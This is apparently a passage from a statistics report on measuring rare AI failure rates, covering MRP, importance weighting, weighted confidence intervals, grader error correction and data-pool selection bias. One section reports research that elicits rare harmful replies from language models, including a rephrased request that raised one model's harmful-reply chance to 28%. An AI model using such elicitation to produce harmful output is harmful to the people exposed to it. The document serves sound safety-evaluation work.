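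Error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ = (1 − f) × (failure rate inside the pool − failure rate outside it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of turns are in the pool, and that the model fails 5 times per 100,000 turns inside the pool and 15 times per 100,000 outside it. The overall rate is 9 per 100,000, so the pool's figure is 44% too low. The correlation between being in the pool and failing is only about −0.005, the same size as the one for Trump's supporters. Such a small correlation can produce this large an error because failures are so rare.

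The two rates could plausibly differ. People may choose temporary chats for subjects they don't want saved, such as sex or self-harm. Business users probably ask for less emotional support and give the model more long tasks. The error could therefore go in opposite directions for different types of failure. Weighting the conversations by topic would not correct the error if people tend to have their riskiest mental health conversations in temporary chats.

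The pool's failure rates would be unbiased estimates for all of ChatGPT only if turns inside and outside the pool failed equally often, for each type of failure. With weights, the two rates would only have to match within each stratum. The developer would also need to know each stratum's share of all traffic and have some conversations from every stratum in the pool.

Williams and colleagues write that developers can compare their forecasts with "what users actually encounter". But their study made and checked its forecasts with conversations from the same pool, so the forecasts could closely match the results they were checked against even if both were wrong in the same way. A shared grader could cause the same problem.

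Comparisons between models are more reliable here too. If failures are always three times as common outside the pool, a new model that halves the rate inside it also halves the rate overall. But a comparison within the pool would be misleading if the new model behaved differently from the old one mainly in business use.

### Checking the missing traffic

An auditor could ask OpenAI to run the same grader on a random sample of the excluded turns, inside its own systems, and release only the counts. With the invented rates above, 200,000 excluded turns would contain about 30 failures, compared with 10 if they failed at the same rate as the included turns. These counts would be the closest equivalent to the CDC's count. The main obstacle is consent. People who refused to share their data may object even to automated grading, and contracts with business customers may forbid it.

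A less intrusive check would compare the pool with all traffic on something the company already records for everyone, such as conversation length. A large difference would be cause for concern, but a close match would prove little about failures. Bradley and colleagues give a similar warning about survey questions with no official figure to check against.

The auditor could also follow the example of Axios-Ipsos and pay a random sample of users to share all their conversations, including temporary ones. If 1,000 people each contributed 100 turns, GPT-5.4's published rates would imply about 110 replies with disallowed sexual content but only about four unsafe replies about self-harm, so such a panel could check only the more common failures. It would also have its own selection problem, because people with the most sensitive conversations might be the least willing to join.

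As a simpler first step, the company could publish the share of turns outside the pool. Readers could then work out how different the missing traffic would have to be to change a conclusion. If 40% of turns were outside the pool, failures would have to be 3.5 times as common there as inside it for the overall rate to be double the published one.

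## Estimating rates in thinly sampled groups: the Xbox election poll and AI evaluations

The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination because its weights could not correct for who chose to answer. A far less representative sample gave much more accurate results in 2012, when researchers polled Xbox players about the US presidential election. The day before the election, their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's vote share was off by 0.6 percentage points. They used *multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP), which estimates the rate in each stratum with a model that also draws on data from similar strata, then weights the estimates by each stratum's share of the target population. AI evaluators have begun to use the first step, and occasionally the second, for kinds of use with too few test cases to give a reliable failure rate.

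### An election poll of gamers

In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people from the last 45 days of the campaign. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

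Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These answers define 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 51 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 176,256 strata, which pollsters call *cells*. Cells averaged about two respondents each, and many cells for older women must have had none, so ordinary direct standardization was not feasible.

| MRP estimate of Obama's share, day before the election | Error in percentage points |
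|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.6 |
| States and Washington, D.C. | Median 1.8, mean 2.5 |
| Groups with one characteristic, such as women | Median 1.5 |
| Groups with two, such as women aged 65 and over | Median 2.4 |

The last two rows treat the 2012 exit poll as the truth, although it is also a survey. For women aged 65 and over, the group one would least expect to reach through a games console, the Xbox estimate was 49.5% and the exit poll estimate was 48.5%.

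The estimates for some larger groups were less accurate, with Obama's share 7 points too high among White moderates and 5 points too high among White independents. Wang and colleagues also forecast the Electoral College, after correcting for how polls had differed from results in past elections. Their median forecast was 312 votes for Obama, who won 332. They thought the forecast gave too much probability to extreme outcomes.

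The evidence comes from one election, and the researchers published their analysis after it. They took the mix of voters from the 2008 exit poll so that the method could have been used during the campaign, but a retrospective analysis is still weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance.

The Xbox poll's large sample helped in a way that the Facebook survey's did not. Although only 7% of the respondents were women, that was still about 24,000 people, many more than an ordinary poll interviews. Extra answers do not remove bias within a cell, but they make it practical to divide people into finer cells, which may be less biased.

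### Estimate each cell, then weight

The first step is a *multilevel logistic regression*. Wang and colleagues fitted one model for whether a person supported either major candidate and another for whether that candidate was Obama. The second can be written as:

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = a + b × vⱼ + u(sex) + u(race) + u(age) + u(education) + u(state) + u(party) + u(ideology) + u(2008 vote)

Here pⱼ is the probability that a major-party supporter in cell j prefers Obama, and vⱼ is Obama's share of the 2008 vote in that person's state. Each u is an adjustment for one category, such as women or Ohio. So far this resembles the hospital models. The difference is that the adjustments for each characteristic come from a common distribution:

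u ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The model estimates σ separately for each characteristic from the data. If states with similar past votes differ little, σ for states is small, and the model keeps each state's adjustment close to zero unless that state has a lot of data. The more these states differ, the larger σ is, and the more closely each state's estimate follows its own respondents. The estimate for older women uses data from all women and all older people.

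The second step, *poststratification*, is direct standardization with the modelled rates. If Nⱼ is the number of voters in cell j:

Estimate = Σ Nⱼ × pⱼ ÷ Σ Nⱼ

Adding up only Ohio's cells gives an estimate for Ohio.

The regression has no terms for combinations of characteristics. If White moderates vote differently from what their race and ideology separately suggest, the regression cannot capture the difference. This may explain part of the 7-point error.

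### Partial pooling

The way a multilevel model combines a group's own data with data from similar groups is called *partial pooling*. A simplified version needs only arithmetic. Suppose that similar groups provide as much information about a new group as 2 failures in 5,000 turns would, or 40 per 100,000. If the new group has k failures in n turns, its estimated rate is:

(2 + k) ÷ (5,000 + n)

| Group's own data (invented) | Own rate per 100,000 | Pooled estimate per 100,000 |
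|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 500 turns | 0 | 36 |
| 1 in 500 | 200 | 55 |
| 10 in 5,000 | 200 | 120 |
| 100 in 50,000 | 200 | 185 |

One failure in 500 turns could easily be bad luck, and zero wouldn't prove safety, so the estimate stays near 40 in either case. With 50,000 turns, the estimate depends mostly on the group's own data.

The figure of 5,000 turns reflects how alike the groups are, and a full multilevel model estimates it partly from the data. If the groups varied more, the other groups might count as only 500 turns at the same rate of 40 per 100,000, and the estimate for a group with one failure in 500 turns would be 120 per 100,000.

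### When a group really is worse

Pooling is dangerous in safety work because a thinly sampled group may really have a high failure rate, which pooling can understate. Suppose the true rate in the new group is 200 per 100,000. A sample of 500 turns will contain one failure on average, so the pooled estimate will average 55 per 100,000, about a quarter of the true rate. The estimate would reach 200 only if the sample contained nine failures, which happens in about one in a million samples.

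The model's uncertainty estimate doesn't reveal the problem either. After one failure in 500 turns, the estimated probability that the group's rate is 200 or higher is about 0.1%. It is this low because of the assumption that the group resembles the others.

The error may barely affect the overall rate. If the group accounts for 1% of traffic, underestimating its rate by 145 per 100,000 lowers the total by about 1.5. But if the same estimates are applied to a companion app where the group accounts for 20% of traffic, the total will be 29 per 100,000 too low. Reweighting is most useful when the target mix differs greatly from the sample, which is also when a pooled estimate for a small group can cause the largest error in the total.

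Adding patient volume to Medicare's model reduced this problem for small hospitals, because the model could then pull their estimates towards one another. The equivalent for a chat assistant would be a term for user distress. If other groups of distressed users had 10 failures in 5,000 turns, the estimate for a group with one failure in 500 turns would be 200 per 100,000, and the estimate for a group with none would be 182.

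That requires knowing in advance what makes the group different. Collecting more data from groups where failure would be serious is safer. In the original example, the group would need about 11,000 turns before its estimate typically reached 150. Publishing each group's raw counts beside its pooled rate would at least let readers see how much of the estimate came from other groups.

### AI evaluations that stop after the first step

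The UK AI Security Institute developed *HiBayES*, a set of multilevel models for AI evaluations, partly because a single test task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars. In one demonstration, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on coding, from 1,257 questions, and 84% on reasoning, from 6,768 questions.

A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them are about reasoning. HiBayES instead weights the two domains equally, which puts overall accuracy at roughly two-thirds. This stops the larger dataset from dominating, but the weights aren't based on how people use the model. A person whose questions are 90% coding should expect an accuracy of about 51%, but HiBayES has no poststratification step to calculate this.

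The model's starting assumptions could also matter a lot in small samples. In this example, the model assumed that domains typically differ by only about 10% in their odds of a correct answer, but the measured odds differed sixfold. Thousands of questions were enough to override this assumption, but with only 20 per domain, it would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This is a bad rule when there are few tests. A model with no failures in 20 tests has a 95% interval from 0% to about 13%, assuming all rates were equally plausible beforehand. A model with 500 failures in 10,000 tests has a narrow interval around 5%. Under this rule, the two would count as equivalent, although the first could be much safer or much more dangerous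 than the second.

Another demonstration used GAIA, a 165-task test for AI agents. Four models made ten attempts at each task, with some models tested at several levels of reasoning effort, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed, so ten attempts provided little more information than one. HiBayES handles this by giving each task its own success rate. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, this statistical model fitted the data better than one without separate rates.

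The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on a closely related technique, *generalized linear mixed models*. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The paper distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy across all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy.

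According to NIST's *New Report*, mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower confidence intervals, but they required more assumptions. The mixed models also showed that the difficulty labels supplied with one science benchmark were only weakly related to which questions were hard for the language models. Using such labels as strata would therefore help an evaluator little. Generalized accuracy still reflects the kinds of question in the benchmark, so it does not give a rate for a product's users.

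*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the amount of pooling from the data. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, used one to estimate the accuracy of four small language models on individual topics:

Estimate = [s² ÷ (s² + A)] × prediction from other topics + [A ÷ (s² + A)] × topic's own average

Here s² is the sampling variance of the topic's own average, and A measures how far topics typically are from their predictions. A topic with few questions has a large s², so its estimate depends mostly on the prediction.

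The researchers drew small samples from large datasets 1,000 times and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the method's mean squared error was 30% lower than that of the topics' own averages, and its confidence intervals were 20% narrower. On one set of text-generation tasks, its error was 60% higher. These figures are averages over topics, so the method can perform well overall and still give a poor estimate for an unusual topic, which is the case that matters most for safety. Descriptions of the topics contributed little to the predictions. Most of the benefit came from data on which language model produced each answer and its confidence in that answer. The method estimates each topic separately and does not weight the results to a usage mix.

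### Adding the usage mix

HIP-LLM, the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, does include poststratification. It pools related tests, such as two sets of coding questions, then weights the estimates by an operational profile:

Overall success rate = Σ Wᵢ × Σ Ωᵢⱼ × θᵢⱼ

Here θᵢⱼ is the success rate on task type j in domain i, Ωᵢⱼ is that task type's share of use within the domain, and Wᵢ is the domain's share of all use. The main results base both shares on dataset sizes, as in the opening section's example.

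HIP-LLM also uses a range of starting assumptions, or *priors*, instead of a single one. In the invented pooling example, an assessor might not know whether to give the similar groups the weight of 500 turns or 5,000. The estimate for a group with one failure in 500 turns would then range from 55 to 120 failures per 100,000 turns. A wide range shows that the answer depends on judgment, but the range covers only the assumptions that the assessor thought to include.

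The study tested the method on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tasks, the error was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points when the weights came from dataset sizes and 0.4 to 1.2 points when they came from the true usage shares. With 19,000 tasks, the error was larger with the true shares (0.6 to 0.8 points) than with dataset sizes (less than 0.1 points).

That does not mean the usage mix is unimportant, because the simulation used two mixes that hardly differed in their effect. In the larger sample, a simple model without pooling gave 59.1% with one set of weights and 59.3% with the other. Some of the large-sample figures must also be wrong, because the published medians for HIP-LLM with the true shares lie outside their own 90% intervals. The comparison of GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 in the opening section better shows why the weights matter.

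Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, apply both steps of MRP to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot. Their method groups conversations by topic, pools the ratings across topics and weights each topic by its share of all conversations. They tested it on a public dataset, treating an AI model's scores as the truth and simulating users who were more likely to rate bad replies.

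The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the bias. Pooling and weighting with vague priors still left errors of 22 to 33 points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points only with prior information about how likely users are to leave a rating when satisfied and when dissatisfied.

An invented example shows why the ratings were not enough. Suppose 1,000 replies on one topic receive 10 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. These counts would result if 90% of the users were satisfied and about 1% of them left a rating, compared with 30% of the dissatisfied users. They would also result if half were satisfied and 2% of them left a rating, compared with 6% of the others. Morandi and Viswanathan say operators can get the necessary information from their feedback channel, but the counts alone don't show which explanation is right. An operator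 could find out by having people grade a random sample of replies.

### What MRP needs

Poststratification requires the size of every cell in the target population, which the separate totals in published usage reports do not provide. Wang and colleagues had an exit poll of 101,638 people, fewer than the number of cells, so at least two-fifths of the cells had no exit-poll respondent. Errors in such small cells can largely cancel out in a national total. An AI developer can measure cell sizes more easily than a pollster because it can count the conversations of each kind in its own logs and does not have to guess who will vote.

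The model also needs characteristics that predict the outcome. The Xbox respondents reported their 2008 vote and which party they supported, both of which strongly predict a vote in 2012. The Facebook survey had nothing comparable for vaccination. For a chat assistant, the nearest equivalent might be whether the previous model failed on the same kind of conversation.

Rare failures make those characteristics harder to use. Roughly half of voters choose each candidate, so nearly every answer helps the model distinguish groups. If a chat assistant fails 40 times per 100,000 turns, a sample as large as the Xbox one would contain about 138 failures. That is fewer than three on average for each of the 51 places in Wang and colleagues' model, before dividing them further by age or topic. Estimates for small groups would then depend heavily on the prior, and the estimate for a group with no data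 would depend entirely on the model.

### Checking the model

The usual way to test a predictive model is to measure its errors on individual cases, but this can select the wrong model for MRP. *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman, 2024) gives an example with two people whose true values are both 0. One model predicts 0 and 1, and another predicts −2 and 2. The second model is worse for each person, but its average is exactly right, while the first model's average is off by 0.5.

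One proposed check removes one cell at a time, refits the model without it and predicts the missing cell. It then sums the signed errors, weighting each by its cell's share of the population, so that positive and negative errors can cancel as they do in the final estimate. In simulations with samples of 1,000 from a population of 20,000, the check ranked the candidate models correctly but considerably understated their errors. It can therefore help an evaluator choose a model, but not decide whether that model is accurate enough.

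The check also compares each prediction with the answers of the people who happened to respond in that cell. In the Facebook survey, vaccinated people were overrepresented among respondents, so a model could have passed the check while reproducing the survey's error.

*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) offers another diagnostic, which computes the weights an MRP estimate implicitly gives to respondents. In one of its survey examples, a subgroup that remained badly out of balance with the population had negative weights, so more "yes" answers from that subgroup would have lowered the estimated share of "yes" answers. If an auditor found that extra failures in some group would lower a product's estimated failure rate, they should examine the model closely before relying on it.

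Wang and colleagues could compare their estimates with an actual election. A developer could run a similar test on its own logs by drawing a lopsided sample, say 93% coding conversations, and using MRP to predict the failure rate in all the logs. It could then check the prediction by grading a large random sample of the logs. Repeating the test with different lopsided samples would show which groups the MRP model estimates poorly, but it would not detect differences between the logs and any traffic they exclude.

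## Rare violations on a content platform, and what weights do to rare AI failures

Borrowing strength between groups saves data but can hide a group that really is worse. An evaluator who controls the sampling can more safely collect extra cases where failures are likely, then correct for the oversampling. The image-sharing platform Pinterest does this every day to measure how much rule-breaking content its users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which estimates *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to violating content. A post that a million people see therefore counts far more than one that hardly anyone sees.

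### Picking risky posts more often

A classifier gives every post a risk score. In the standard setting, a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views times its score. A language model then labels the selected posts according to the written policy. The score affects which posts enter the sample but not their labels.

Violations are much more common in this sample than on the platform. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for that by dividing each post's contribution by its chance of selection:

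Prevalence = Σ (Cⱼ × Yⱼ ÷ pⱼ) ÷ Σ (Cⱼ ÷ pⱼ)

Both sums run over the sampled posts. Cⱼ is the number of views of post j, Yⱼ is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and pⱼ is the post's chance of selection. Because pⱼ is proportional to views times score, the views cancel and each post counts in proportion to 1 ÷ score.

Pinterest knows these selection chances because it sets them, whereas the Facebook survey's weights had to correct for unknown differences between people who answered and people who didn't. A poor classifier makes Pinterest's estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every post has some chance of selection. To ensure this, the company adds a small constant to every score and gives posts without a score a typical one, such as the day's median.

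The example below uses invented numbers.

| | Risky posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views | 1% | 99% |
| Risk score | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Posts sampled | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations found | 250 | 1 |
| Weight per post (1 ÷ score) | 1.01 | 100 |
| Weighted violations | 252.5 | 100 |
| Weighted posts | 5,050.5 | 500,000 |

The estimate is 352.5 ÷ 505,050.5, or 69.8 violating views per 100,000. Without weights it would have been 2,510.

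A plain random sample of 10,000 views would have contained about seven violations, compared with 251 here, but the standard error falls only from about 26 to 20 per 100,000. The one violation that the classifier missed contributes 19.8 of the estimated 69.8 per 100,000, and a second missed violation would have raised the estimate to 89.6. Dobi and colleagues report the same problem in production, where a few heavily weighted posts can sway a day's estimate.

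### Pinterest's precision and costs

Over a year of daily runs, the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. As the example shows, they may reduce the number of labels needed by less than those factors suggest. Labels from the language model cost about 95% less than human ones and arrive within a day instead of days or weeks. On posts that experts had already labelled, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'.

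With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. The formula behind this estimate assumes that errors on different days are independent, which Dobi and colleagues treat as a best case and check against past data. They say that day-to-day movements often come more from labelling problems and shifts in topic than from sampling error. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with another platform's.

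This precision would not extend to rare AI failures. By the same formula, detecting a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day requires at least 800 violations in each day's sample. If a chat assistant fails 10 times per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 10,000 replies will contain about one failure. Using a classifier as helpful as Pinterest's best to choose the sample would raise that to 11.

### Twenty prompts that represent 5% of use

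Weights cause more trouble when a sample has too few cases from a risky kind of use than when it has too many. Suppose an evaluator tests an assistant on 10,000 prompts, and only 20 of them (0.2%) come from a risky kind of use that makes up 5% of real traffic. Each of those 20 gets a weight of 25, while the other 9,980 get weights of about 0.95.

One failure among the 20 attempts adds 25 ÷ 10,000, or 250 per 100,000, to the estimated failure rate. Zero failures would add nothing, but that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 13.9% in that kind of use. Because that use is 5% of traffic, it could add up to almost 700 failures per 100,000.

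The usual warning sign for uneven weights is the *effective sample size* of the statistician Leslie Kish, which Pinterest also shows on its dashboards:

Effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

Kish's formula gives this test an effective sample size of about 4,640, which overstates how tightly the test bounds the overall failure rate. A simple random sample of 4,640 prompts with no failures would put that rate below about 65 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the bound that the 20 prompts allow. The formula uses only the weights, so it takes no account of where failures happen. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) links it to the chi-square divergence, which measures the overall distance between the sample and the target population. That distance is small here because 95% of traffic is well covered.

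### How large a weighted sample must be

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general result about how much data weighting needs. They measure distance by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for a set of strata is:

D = Σ target share × log(target share ÷ sample share)

The required sample size is roughly e^D. Below that size the estimate can easily be badly wrong, and above it the error becomes small. The threshold is sharp only if the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average across the target population.

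Because D is in the exponent, the required sample grows very quickly as D increases. One of their examples uses sequences of 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. D is 8.2, so the required sample is around 3,700 sequences. With 200 tosses, D doubles, which squares the required sample to about 14 million. The required sample also grows quickly when an evaluator reweights old conversations on many independent characteristics at once, since each one adds to D.

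In the invented test, D is 0.11 and e^D is 1.1, so this version of the result is no better than Kish's formula at revealing the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a second version for rare events, which measures the distance from the sample to the target population's *failures* instead of to all its cases. Suppose the rare kind of use fails 1% of the time and nothing else fails. The required sample is then on the order of 50,000 prompts, enough for the evaluator to expect one failure. With 10,000 prompts, there is an 82% chance of seeing none.

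An evaluator cannot calculate this distance without knowing where the failures are. Estimating the error from the test results doesn't help either, because with no failures the estimate is zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this error estimate can look acceptable at a sample size unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. They suggest instead requiring the heaviest case's share of the total weight to be below, say, 1%. In the test it is 0.25%, so this check doesn't detect the problem either. They give a similar counterexample, in which one outcome has half the target's probability but almost never appears in the sample.

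### Intervals for weighted counts

A confidence interval can include the warning that these checks miss. Fay and Feuer's method, which health statisticians developed for age-standardized death rates, allows for one more failure than the sample contained, in the most heavily weighted stratum. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, describe the calculation. If each failure in stratum s adds uₛ to the estimated rate and there were xₛ of them:

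y = Σ uₛxₛ and v = Σ uₛ²xₛ

The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution (a skewed curve over positive numbers) with mean y and variance v. The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y + u and variance v + u², where u is the largest of the uₛ. If there were no failures, the lower limit is zero.

In the invented test, u is 250 per 100,000:

| Failures in the test | Estimate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
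|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 to 922 |
| One, in ordinary use | 9.5 | 0.2 to 928 |
| One, in the rare kind of use | 250 | 6 to 1,393 |

The first upper limit is higher than the earlier figure of almost 700 mainly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above it instead of 5%.

The method also gives an interval for the direct comparison of Tesla's European crash rates, which lacked one. The manual rate was 3.5 times the rate with driver assistance, which was based on six collisions. If we treat the manual rate as exact, the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.6 to 9.6.

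Talih and colleagues compared Fay and Feuer's intervals with three narrower versions, using simulations and American county death records. For rare causes of death in groups whose age distribution differed sharply from the standard population's, the narrower intervals sometimes contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. Fay and Feuer's intervals contained it at least 95% of the time, though they are often wider than necessary and nobody has proved that they always reach 95%. The extra width is worth accepting for safety claims based on a handful of failures.

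### Trimming the weights

Some evaluators cap large weights to limit the damage they do, which is called *trimming*. If the evaluator caps the weights in the test at 5 and rescales the others, a failure in the rare kind of use adds 50 per 100,000 instead of 250. But that kind of use then counts as 1% of traffic instead of 5%.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in the rare kind of use and 0.01% elsewhere. The overall rate is then 59.5 per 100,000, while the trimmed estimate averages 19.9. The trimmed estimate's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 47, compared with 112 for the untrimmed estimate, which is usually far too low and occasionally far too high. Trimming can therefore be sensible for someone who wants the smallest typical error over many estimates. It is a poor choice for a safety claim, because in this example it removes two-thirds of the risk from the estimate on average,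 and a larger test with the same mix and cap would not correct this. An evaluator who trims should also publish the untrimmed figure and the share of traffic that each stratum represents after trimming.

It is better to prevent large weights when choosing the sample. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, concentrate their tests on prompts that are likely to cause failures but draw a fixed fraction from the original distribution. If that fraction is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate stays unbiased. In the invented test, the simplest remedy is to write 280 more prompts of the rare kind. The weight would fall from 25 to 1.7, and if none of the resulting 300 prompts caused a failure, the upper limit on that kind's contribution would be about 50 per 100,000.

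### Kinds of use with no test cases

If the test had contained no prompts of the rare kind, no weight could have represented them. Rescaling the other weights to add up to 100% would amount to assuming that the AI fails as often in the missing use as in the rest. Replayed traffic has the same gap when a product gains a new feature.

An evaluator can report bounds instead. Let m be the missing share of traffic and r the failure rate in the part that the test covers. The missing part's own rate must be somewhere between 0 and 100%, so the overall rate is between:

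(1 − m) × r and (1 − m) × r + m

With 5% of use missing and a measured rate of 20 per 100,000, the bounds on the overall rate are 19 and 5,019 per 100,000. The upper bound is too high to be much use, but the data alone don't support a lower one. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to state an assumption. If failures are at most ten times as common in the missing use as in the rest, the overall rate is at most 29 per 100,000. A reader can also work backwards, as with the conversations outside OpenAI's pool. Failures would have to be more than 31 times as common in the missing use as in the rest to push the overall rate above 50 per 100,000. Because the measured rate is also uncertain, the upper bounds should use the upper confidence limit for r.

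### Estimating rare harmful replies with fewer samples

A model can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then give a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one reply to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model complied at least once with 74% of them.

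Sampling that many replies takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample replies from the copy, and apply importance weighting with the original model as the target. Others have tried different ways of finding failures sooner. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain the copy for each event they want to measure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered. They pause it partway through its replies, put more effort into continuing those that seem likely to turn harmful, and adjust the weights to account for this.

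| Study | Sampled more often | Saving over plain sampling | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful replies, from an altered copy | 10–20 times | Harmful requests, false claims and flattery |
| Yang, Mittal and colleagues | Rare outputs, from a retrained copy | Over 800 times on average | Particular tokens (words or parts of words), with probabilities below 1 in 10 million |
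| Kim and colleagues | Prompts that often cause errors | Up to 156 times, but at most about 17 in all but one case | School arithmetic |
| Liu and colleagues | Partial replies that may turn harmful | About 2 times at best | Toxic stories from a very small model |

These savings can't be used to rank the methods, because the events differ in rarity and plain sampling gets worse as events get rarer. The estimates behind the largest saving are also very uncertain. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, Yang, Mittal and colleagues' estimates on the smaller of two models were within a factor of about 16 of the truth 95% of the time. In the arithmetic study, a failure meant that most of several attempts were wrong. That makes failures more predictable, so the savings would be smaller for products that give each user a single reply.

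All the methods that alter the model need access to its internal parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial assistants. The altered copy must also be able to produce every kind of failure that the original can. If the copy nearly always misbehaves in one way and the original usually misbehaves in another, most samples will miss the original's failures and the estimate will be too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues warn that researchers cannot tell from a sample's weights whether it has missed some kinds of failure.

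Liu and colleagues collected stories using a strict definition of toxicity, then widened the definition and reused the stories. Two methods that had aimed their sampling at the strict definition, including the one from Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' own method, which always samples from the original model, gave estimates within about 2% of the correct value.

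Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that estimation methods can return zero for the rarest events. They argue that when safety is at stake, researchers should penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Methods that tended to overestimate did best under this scoring.

Most of these studies estimate the chance of failure for a fixed prompt, not the failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A 2025 method by Jones and colleagues, which Angell and colleagues build on, uses the riskiest prompts in a test to forecast the highest risk among a large number of future prompts, but it still assumes that those prompts will resemble the tested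 ones.

### When most flags are false

Labeling mistakes also carry over into a weighted estimate. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 replies are bad, and an AI grader catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies. It will flag about 109 replies, about 100 of them wrongly.

Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the grader flags a share r of bad replies and a share f of good ones:

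True rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

With the exact error rates, the formula turns 109 flags per 100,000 back into 10 bad replies. But the evaluator has to estimate f. People who check 10,000 good replies will typically find about ten false flags, which is compatible with an f from 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected rate is 68 per 100,000 at the low end of that range and negative at the high end.

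Medical surveys have the same difficulty. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Melbourne, where 77 of 4,799 blood samples tested positive. The test had given 3 false positives in 800 samples from before the pandemic. The formula gives a true rate of about 1.3%, but chance variation in the false-positive count alone makes anything from 0.5% to 1.6% plausible. The original analysis combined the correction with multilevel regression and poststratification. As the statisticians added more characteristics to the model, the estimated rate kept falling, even when the model only had to reproduce its own sample's average. Weak starting assumptions had led the model to pool groups too strongly and attribute too many positives to test error. Comparing a model's output with the raw sample average is an easy way to catch this problem.

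Pinterest monitors its grader's error rates but does not correct its main figure for them. As with the Facebook survey, the figure is therefore safer to use for following trends than for judging the level.

A grader's error rate can also depend on the mix of uses. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.05% of good replies in ordinary conversations and 1.05% in distress-related ones. Its average false-flag rate is then 0.1% on a product where 5% of conversations are distress-related, and 0.25% on a companion app where 20% are. Correcting the app's failure rate with the first product's average would leave in about 150 false failures per 100,000 replies. Correcting each stratum separately, then weighting the corrected rates by the target mix, avoids this problem. It also requires human labels from every stratum, and the corrections will be least reliable in the strata with the least data.

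In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by estimating the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. Their stratified version groups replies by how confident the grader was. It had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative they tested, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. The method is biased if the range is wrong.

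When failures are as rare as 10 in 100,000, it may be simpler to have people read every flagged reply. In the example, they would read 109 replies per 100,000 and remove the false flags without any formula. The one bad reply that the grader missed is much harder to find. Reading 10,000 unflagged replies at random would probably turn up nothing, which would still be compatible with about 30 missed failures per 100,000. Reviewers could instead use the grader's scores to pick the unflagged replies they read, as Pinterest picks posts. This would find more of the misses, except those that the grader scored as clearly safe.
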